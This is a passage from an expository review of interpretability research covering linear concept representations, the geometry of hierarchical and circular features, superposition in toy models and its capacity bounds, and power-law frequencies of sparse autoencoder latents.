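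log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α (h · g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. Adding a vector s to h changes this logarithm by α (s · g). To change gender and nothing else, s must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the vectors of all concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as language.

A model's output probabilities don't determine the angles between its concept vectors, so they can't settle whether two concepts are perpendicular. If we double the second entry of every output vector u(y) and halve the second entry of every h, all the dot products h · u(y) stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But the perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor either set of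 angles.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles by a rule, that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated, so that learning that the word is French says little about its gender. From this they derive a family of possible inner products (generalized dot products), with one free constant per dimension. They have no principle for setting these constants and take the simplest choice:

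⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ C⁻¹ g′

Here C is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's output vectors. The formula rescales the space so that these vectors are equally spread out in every direction, an operation known as whitening. In the rescaled space, the vector for reading a concept is the same as the vector for changing it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested this claim on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard analogy test set, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rare ones. For each word pair, the paper estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well the left-out pair lined up with it, compared with 100,000 random pairs. The real pairs lined up much better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish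 direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. Adding increasing multiples of the gender vector to the representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

The equations do not explain why the pairs share a direction, so that part of the theory rests on measurement. Many features don't come in word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example and notes that one pair can stand for several concepts (king and queen are also playing cards). The theory also covers only the final layer, but Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. They consider this mismatch an open problem.

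### Categories and hierarchies

"Is an animal" has no natural opposite word, so counterfactual pairs cannot define it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define it by how steering should change the model's output. Steering the model towards animals should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word's vector. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word's vector is zero.

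This gives the vector a definite length as well as a direction, so such vectors can be added and subtracted. A set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish is represented by a polytope, a solid figure with one corner for each member. Hierarchy is represented by perpendicular vectors. Pushing a model towards animals should not make it favour birds over mammals, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. It must also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors.

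In their experiments, Park and colleagues used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each category's vector in the model Gemma-2B from 70 percent of its words. For the nouns, they projected the remaining 30 percent onto the vector, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members fell to about 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

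The evidence for perpendicularity was weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with nonsense categories (toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus) and with untrained output vectors, and found much the same right angles and polytopes. Whitening largely explains this result. For example, it might make the vectors for dog, sandwich and running exactly perpendicular, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the three words are treated as a category whose vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the difference between dog and the category is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). This is perpendicular to the category vector, just as the theorem requires of mammals and animals. Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all exactly perpendicular, but random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

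In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and reported new ones. Random categories also produced right angles when the larger category included the smaller one's words. But when he estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors and remained for the real ones. This answers the objection that high dimensions alone explain the right angles. However, the new test nearly repeats the held-out-word test, because it mostly shows that mammals not used to estimate the animal vector project onto it as other animals do.

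### Circles, magnitudes and curves

The experiments so far concern features with a yes or no answer. The day of the week has seven values in a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange these values in a circle. They looked for groups of similar directions in sparse autoencoders and tested whether each group was irreducible. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together. The circles of days, months and years ranked among the least reducible of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

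On a perfect circle of seven days, the dot product with the Monday direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A probe with a threshold can pick out Monday, but no single direction gives the position in the week, because days on opposite sides of that direction have the same or similar dot products with it.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions. They located the circle with a linear probe, moved the representation of the starting day to the position of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as swapping the layer's entire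 representation of the starting day. GPT-2 also has the circles but does little better than chance on the same questions, so finding a clear geometric structure doesn't prove that a model can compute with it.

Small recurrent networks depart further from the hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest, with 48 or 64 dimensions, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. A simplified version of this would store the digits 7 and 3 as the single number 7.3. Adding 0.1 raises the second digit by one, so steering works, but a linear probe cannot recover that digit because reading it requires first removing the 7. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network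 has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Their interventions, which used each position's scale to predict and replace the token there, showed that the smallest networks had learned only this solution. Networks with 128 dimensions or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism.

The third kind of exception comes from a large language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires it to represent how many characters the line already has. The count lies along a curve that winds through a subspace of about six dimensions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart unless the line were very long, and giving every count its own dimension would use too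 many dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the representation in this subspace with the average for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly.

### Whether the hypothesis can be refuted

Chris Olah, one of the researchers who popularized the hypothesis, replied in a 2024 note that linearity never required features to be one-dimensional. He defines a representation as linear if it combines features by adding their vectors and represents a stronger feature with a longer vector. The circle of days fits this definition well. Its plane adds to the rest of the representation like any other feature, and Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius varies with intensity, which makes the whole structure more like a cone. They accept Olah's point and now call their features nonlinear only in the sense that they are not one-dimensional. The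 curve of character counts also fits, since it occupies its own subspace. The onion does not fit because it uses vector length to mark position and so cannot also use it for intensity.

The widened hypothesis can be tested only if it limits the number of dimensions a feature can have. Without a limit, any representation of width m counts as a single m-dimensional feature, so no measurement could count against the claim. Engels and colleagues propose that representations are sums of many irreducible features, each low-dimensional and each in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. In practice irreducibility is a matter of degree, so deciding which features qualify takes some judgement. Engels and colleagues also don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

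A similar difficulty is deciding how many features the hypothesis covers. The strong version, that all features are one-dimensional directions, is easy to refute, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of it "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are one-dimensional directions, because its defenders can always reply that they didn't mean that feature. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak version.

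Their remedy is to make the claim about one feature at a time. A researcher has to name the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error that would count as failure, and say whether the claim is that a probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. The choice of feature changed the result for a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. A researcher who tested only for colour would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

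Claims of this kind can be shown to be false, but a long list of them is not yet a law, because a law would predict which features are linear in which models. Lee and colleagues write that no explanation of this exists, although relations between words that often occur together in the training text seem more likely to be linear.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate more generally that the sparse-sum version holds for all inputs, with a fixed set of directions and a cap on how many are active at once. They also require that different sparse combinations never produce nearly the same vector, which excludes the onion, where every position shares a direction. From this they predict which features sparse autoencoders of different sizes should have in common. The predictions largely held in two embedding models. The postulate assumes that there are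 far more features than dimensions.

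## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that stores features as directions can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, as long as it can tolerate the interference between overlapping features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that do this and worked out when the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

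Researchers studied superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which are single entries of an activation vector that respond to several unrelated things. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove there are more features than neurons, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular. Evidence for superposition therefore has to come from the directions, which are easier to measure if we know what the features are.

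### The toy model

In the toy model the experimenter chooses the features. The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each x_i is zero with some fixed probability, usually a high one, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction of feature i, so h is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. The network also uses these directions to read the features back. Written out for one feature, the output is

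x′_i = ReLU( |w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other active features. Training minimizes the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where the weight I_i is the importance of feature i.

### Why overlap pays

Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum rewards the network for giving each feature a direction of length 1. The second penalizes every overlap, positive or negative. A linear network does best by giving perpendicular directions to the m most important features and dropping the rest, as happened with 20 features and 5 dimensions. Making the features rarer doesn't change the outcome, because a rare feature interferes less often but representing it also helps less often.

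Suppose that only feature i is active, at strength 1. With the ReLU, the unwanted output for feature j is ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j), which is zero whenever the overlap w_i · w_j is negative. A slightly negative bias b_j also removes the output caused by small positive overlaps. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs with two or more active features, which quickly become uncommon as features get rarer.

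Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and their directions are +1 and −1, so the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. The readouts ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active, h is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both, for a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². The network can instead store only the first feature and always output the average value p for the second, for an average error of p(1 − p). A linear readout of x₁ − x₂ explains at most half the variance of each feature, so its total error is also at least p(1 − p).

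| p | One feature dropped | Both stored, linear readout | Both stored, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

With a ReLU, storing both features gives a lower error than storing only one when p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 the error is about fifty times smaller. Storing both doesn't reduce the error at any p if the readout is linear.

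Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size, varying how rare the features were and how important the second one was. The second feature was either not represented, represented alone in the dimension, or represented there along with the first, with abrupt boundaries between the three outcomes. They also calculated the losses for the candidate arrangements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and found the same kind of jump where one arrangement's loss falls below another's. They call this a phase change, meaning only that it is discontinuous. In physics, the term strictly applies in the limit of an infinitely large system.

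### From polytopes to random directions

Three features fit in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, where every overlap is −½. If only one is active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is exact. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of this arrangement using red, green and blue as the features. A dark red of (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink of (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same vector, so no decoder can distinguish them. The ambiguity disappears if every colour mixes at most two of the three features.

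Five features in a plane form a pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31, so the network needs a negative bias, which also weakens the signal. A bias of −0.45, with the directions lengthened to 1.20, could cancel the overlap completely and still give an output of 1 for a fully active feature, but a half-active feature would then come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. Trained networks use a smaller bias, which leaves some interference.

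To compare such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues calculated what share of a dimension each feature occupies:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. Each feature has a share of ½ in an opposite pair and 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ in a triangle. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜, the values for tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms, respectively. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other least.

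Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to the toy model. That caution looks right, because a modest change of architecture can remove the polytopes. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues found that a quadratic version of the model tends to form one large block of overlapping features, where the ReLU version forms small polytopes.

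A weaker regularity holds for any arrangement, because it is a theorem. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The n-by-n matrix of their dot products has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal, which gives n²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the diagonal contributes n of it. Dividing what is left by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

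mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this, a result known as the Welch bound. The three colours reach it exactly, since √(1/4) = ½.

When n is much larger than m, the right-hand side is close to 1/m. The expected squared overlap between random directions is exactly 1/m. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, for example, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 0.00099, while random directions give 0.001, or a typical overlap of about 0.03. Careful arrangement can therefore lower the mean by only 1 percent here, so a mean squared overlap near 1/m is poor evidence that training has arranged the features in any special way.

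### How many features fit

Suppose k of the n features are active at strength 1, in random directions in m dimensions. Each adds interference with a mean square of 1/m to every other feature's readout, and because the signs vary, the total has a typical size of √(k/m). Among n readouts, the worst error is about √(2 log n) times the typical one. To tell active features from inactive ones with a threshold, the network has to keep this worst error below a fixed fraction of 1, so m must grow in proportion to k log n.

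Researchers in compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, had derived nearly the same formula by 2006. If m is at least a constant times k log(n/k), a random matrix W preserves enough information for exact recovery of every input with k active features. But the decoder has to search among all the inputs x that satisfy Wx = h for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which one layer of a network can't do.

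The width of roughly k² that Garg and colleagues found for linear probes comes from requiring the readout to work for every pattern of active features. In the worst pattern, all k interferences have the same sign, so they add up to k times a typical overlap rather than √k times. Random directions overlap by at most about √(log n / m), so keeping k times this overlap below a fixed tolerance requires a width of about k² log n. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions does much better, even if the reading directions differ from the stored ones. Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much.

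The quadratic requirement comes from a small minority of activation patterns, so it does not contradict the toy model, which also reads its features with one linear map, a bias and a ReLU. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse that readout for features that are either on or off. With suitable directions, it identifies almost all random patterns with up to about m / log n active features. If it must identify every pattern, the limit drops to about √m for the best-arranged directions and √(m / log n) for random ones.

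| Readout | Patterns it must handle | Width needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest solution | all | k log(n/k) |
| One linear map, with or without a threshold | all | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| One ReLU layer | almost all | k log n |

In every row, n appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. Each row describes what some set of directions can do, but training may not find that set. Nobody knows n or k for a language model, so these results can't yet be used to predict how many features one stores.

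### From partial to full representation

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied what training finds when there are many features. They used the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which E = 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, the first group expanded until it included every feature. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was already present before the transition from partial to full representation.

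The explanation is a trade-off. A dropped feature costs a fixed amount of error, B. A represented feature suffers interference from all the other represented ones, so its cost grows with their number r and falls with the width. Adding up all the features gives

total error ≈ A r²/m + B(n − r)

where A and B depend only on the statistics of the data. The minimum is at r = Bm/2A. When this value reaches n, nothing is left to drop, and with the formulas that Guo and colleagues derive for A and B this happens at

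m* = c × E log(n/E)

The number c depends on how much the strength of an active feature varies. For the distribution they used, c is 1, and the critical width for 50 active features out of 10,000 is about 265. Because r approaches n smoothly, the transition is continuous, unlike the jumps in the two-feature network.

When Guo and colleagues varied E and rescaled the widths by E log(n/E), the transitions coincided. The growth law for m* has therefore been both derived and tested for the toy model. The constant is less certain, because the simple formula mispredicts the effect of varying strengths. The formula also implies that r/m stays constant below the transition, but in the trained networks this ratio rose to a peak near the transition. It assumes that log(n/E) is very large, which no experiment can achieve.

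Below the critical width, the loss is proportional to E and depends only weakly on the width. Above it, the loss grows roughly as E² and falls as 1/m, which is one proposed explanation of scaling laws. For real models, Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss stopped falling at a floor when the width was below a critical value of the same form.

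All this assumes that every feature is equally common. When Guo and colleagues made feature frequencies follow a power law, the network represented the more common features first. The transition came at a larger width, and the loss was lower. Their main approximation predicts no change in the loss above the transition, because it treats all represented features alike. But in the trained networks, common features took up more than an equal share of the space. A correction for this correctly predicts the direction of the effects, but its numbers are accurate only when the frequencies are nearly equal.

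### Correlated features

The theory so far also assumes that features are independent, so interference is noise. Real features often occur together, and then interference can help. If two features are always active together and equally strong, a network can store both in a single dimension by giving each the weight 1/√2. Each readout is then ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals both x₁ and x₂. Half of each correct readout comes from the other feature, and the network doesn't need a ReLU. If one feature did appear alone, both readouts would be half its strength.

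Elhage and colleagues had already tested correlated features in the toy model. The network made these features perpendicular when it had room, placed them side by side when it had less, and merged them into one when it had less still. It tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the toy model's network on text instead of synthetic data. The features are the 10,000 most common words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding words such as "the", and each input records which of them occur in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), although none of their directions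 were perpendicular. "Christmas" lay close to the winter months, so seeing "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

The word "Beatles" shows both effects. The network hardly reconstructed it when it was the only active word. In real passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members reached R² values above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages that contain it. The negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from outputting the word for passages that covered similar topics but didn't contain it.

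Whether training produces the helpful kind of interference depends on the network's width and on weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters. Storing n features separately takes n directions of about length 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. If the data lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, the total for projecting onto it is only m. In the example of the two identical features, the totals are 2 and 1. Weight decay therefore favours the projection, and so does a very narrow network. With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed clusters. With 800, the clusters weakened, but adding weight decay brought them back. In still wider networks, the months became perpendicular and their circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals kept their order up to greater widths.

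Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete account of which mechanism dominates when, and a list of the words in a passage is much simpler than what a language model represents. Co-occurrence also doesn't explain every circle. Networks that learn modular addition (adding as on a clock face) arrange the numbers in circles because they compute with the numbers' sines and cosines, even though no two numbers occur together more often than others. But the results on text undermine one assumption behind the capacity formulas. If words that occur together share directions because it helps, overlap isn't purely harmful, and the number of separate features n is no longer well defined. Guo and colleagues only consider correlations that are the same for every pair of features, so their critical width may not apply to language.

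### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "red car" from "red" and "car". Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. When the features were sparse, the network computed them with fewer neurons than features by using the same neurons for several features.

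How far such sharing can go depends more on the number of parameters than on the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that rests on counting. Suppose a network must be able to output a given set of q ANDs (features such as "red and car") in any order, with its parameters determining which order. Specifying one of the q! orders takes about q log q bits. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m layers and limited precision contains on the order of m² bits, so q can be at most about m²/log m. Storing q features takes only about log q dimensions, so a layer can store exponentially many features but compute only about m² new ones. The bound applies to architectures that must handle every ordering, and computing one particular list of ANDs may take far fewer parameters.

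Also in 2024, Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of n features at once. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. To read off the AND of a particular pair, you average the neurons connected to both features. According to Shi and colleagues, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log n, or roughly as √n if the input features are in superposition. The eighth power of a logarithm can still be large. For a million features, it is about 25 billion (using base 2), compared with 500 billion if each pair had its own neuron.

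In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated exact constants for a simpler task, reading ANDs directly from a vector that stores k active features in random directions w_i. The dot product of this vector with w_i + w_j is about 0, 1 or 2 when neither, one or both of features i and j are active, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the AND. Getting every pair right with high probability takes a width of 8k log n, or 2k log n with the best threshold. Both widths double if the average number of errors must also go to zero, because pairs share features and one unlucky draw produces many errors at once. These constants hold when log k is negligible next to log n, and the full theory agreed with simulations. The constants are derived rather than fitted, which is rare in this field. However, each pair has its own output unit, so the computed ANDs don't have to fit into a narrow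 layer.

It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the others, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. A year later, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's design had added a linear term to the task, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the task without the linear term. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each.

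Probes can't settle the question, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make every AND of their inputs readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe for "red and car" could therefore succeed on an untrained network.

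## How often features occur

Most capacity formulas for superposition assume that all features are equally common. But many researchers assume that in real networks a few features occur very often and most occur very rarely, in roughly the proportions linguists have found for words.

### Zipf's law

Count every word in a long text and rank the words from most to least common. The second word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on:

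frequency of the word at rank r = C / r

On a log-log plot of word frequency against rank, Zipf's law is a line with slope −1. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf made the pattern famous, although the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had described it earlier. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the slope gets steeper than −2 among rare words. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 texts. The best version passed a statistical test on just over 40 percent of the texts.

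Zipf's law has no agreed explanation. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) reproduces the curve in a simulation where word classes differ in size and words are neither too specific nor too general. Random typing also produces a similar curve, but *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) shows that the resemblance fails statistical tests. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) gives a more general explanation. If a hidden variable differs from case to case, the pooled data can follow Zipf's law even when the data for each value of the variable are far from it. A Zipf curve in a neural network would therefore be weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

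The simplest reason to expect a law for how often features occur is that some features correspond to single words or names. A feature for Rwanda should occur about as often as people write about Rwanda. The argument is weaker for features such as "mentions a month", whose frequency combines the frequencies of many words.

### Counting how often latents fire

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers measure how often the latents of sparse autoencoders fire instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with one latent for each direction. A latent fires on a token (a word or piece of a word) if its weight for that token isn't zero, and its firing frequency is the share of sampled tokens it fires on.

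Latents differ from words in one important way. Each position in a text has exactly one word, so word frequencies add up to 1. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest weights, k latents fire on every token, so their frequencies add up to k. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, Zipf's formula would require

C = 64 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16,384) ≈ 6.2

The most common latent would have to fire 6.2 times per token, which is impossible, so the curve must be flatter at the top, whatever the features are like.

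In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) proposed that the importance of latents follows a power law (the Dictionary Power Law Hypothesis). They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They then fitted straight lines on log-log axes to three quantities measured on 100,000 tokens of new text.

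| Quantity | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
| Mean squared weight | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.741 to 0.857 |
| Spread of the dictionary's directions (eigenvalues) | −0.54 to −0.72 | 0.916 to 0.922 |

Firing frequencies follow the line only in the middle of the range, and the rarest latents fire much less often than it predicts. The small sample can't fully explain this, because with C = 6.2 even the rarest of 16,384 latents would fire about 38 times in 100,000 tokens. The evidence, which Peter and Søgaard call strong, comes from one layer of one model. An R² below 0.9 is unimpressive for a ranked list, which always slopes downward, and a formal test of a power law requires more than an R².

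*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports a closer fit with a formula that makes a latent's frequency proportional to 1/(r + β)^α, where r is its rank by frequency. The constant β flattens the curve for the most frequent latents. For publicly available TopK autoencoders, the fit has an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. For GPT-2, the fitted values are α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents again fire less often than the formula predicts.

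Counting the latents in each frequency range shows the bend more clearly. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) did this in *Position* for a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to compare latents between training runs. Each of their bins covers a 22-fold range of frequencies.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |
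| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |

From each row to the one below, the number of latents rises 108-fold, then less than threefold, and then falls, whereas Zipf's law predicts a rise of about 22-fold each time. On a ranked plot of the same data, the slope is about −0.7 between ranks 33 and 3,581 and about −2.3 between ranks 3,581 and 13,594, rather than the constant −1 that Zipf's law predicts. This hump looks more like a lognormal distribution, though five bins are too few to be sure. A lognormal can resemble a power law over part of its range, as *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) illustrates for words.

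### Budgets, images and eigenvalues

Ayonrinde also built the Zipf curve into an autoencoder. In his feature-choice design, each latent has a budget, the number of tokens on which it fires in every batch of training data. He compared a uniform budget with one that followed the Zipf curve by measuring how well the language model predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original representation. The Zipf budget did better by more than 10 percent of the loss recovered. This is good evidence that equal frequencies are wrong, but a uniform budget is a weak baseline, and a lognormal budget might do just as well as the Zipf one.

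He suggests two possible reasons for the curve. One is that features may be the units of a model's computation, as words are the units of sentences, and so follow the same law as words. The other is that latents that fire often early in training may receive more updates, become more useful and so fire even more often. If the second explanation is right, the curve could appear in the autoencoder even if the language model's own features had quite different frequencies.

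In images, the slope depends strongly on the data. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) trained one autoencoder on an image model's representations, then applied it to seven sets of pictures, including birds, cars and food. For each latent, they counted the images in which it was among the 16 strongest. The slopes ranged from −1.20 to −2.32, with R² between 0.917 and 0.973. The network and autoencoder were the same throughout, so these differences must come from the image sets, and the slope is not a constant of the network.

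Eigenvalue spectra are a separate matter, although Peter and Søgaard treat them as part of the same hypothesis. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) treated the directions of all the latents in a dictionary as a cloud of points and measured its variance along perpendicular axes. A cloud of random directions would have about equal variance along every axis. For Gemma-2-2b, the variance along the 100 widest axes fell roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in an early and a late layer. At a slope of −0.47, the variance falls by a factor of only about 9 over 100 axes, which is a narrow range for identifying a power law. The calculation also gives every latent equal weight, however often it fires, so it doesn't measure frequency. Li and colleagues leave the origin of the pattern open.

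### Which concepts a dictionary contains

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from concepts instead of latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which concepts had their own latent. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly at the end of the phrase, and had the model describe what those latents respond to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept.

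The model could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Chemical elements almost always had a latent if the training text mentioned them often, but not if it mentioned them rarely. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The frequency at which a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent was similar across categories. It was always slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens.

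| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | 1 / live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

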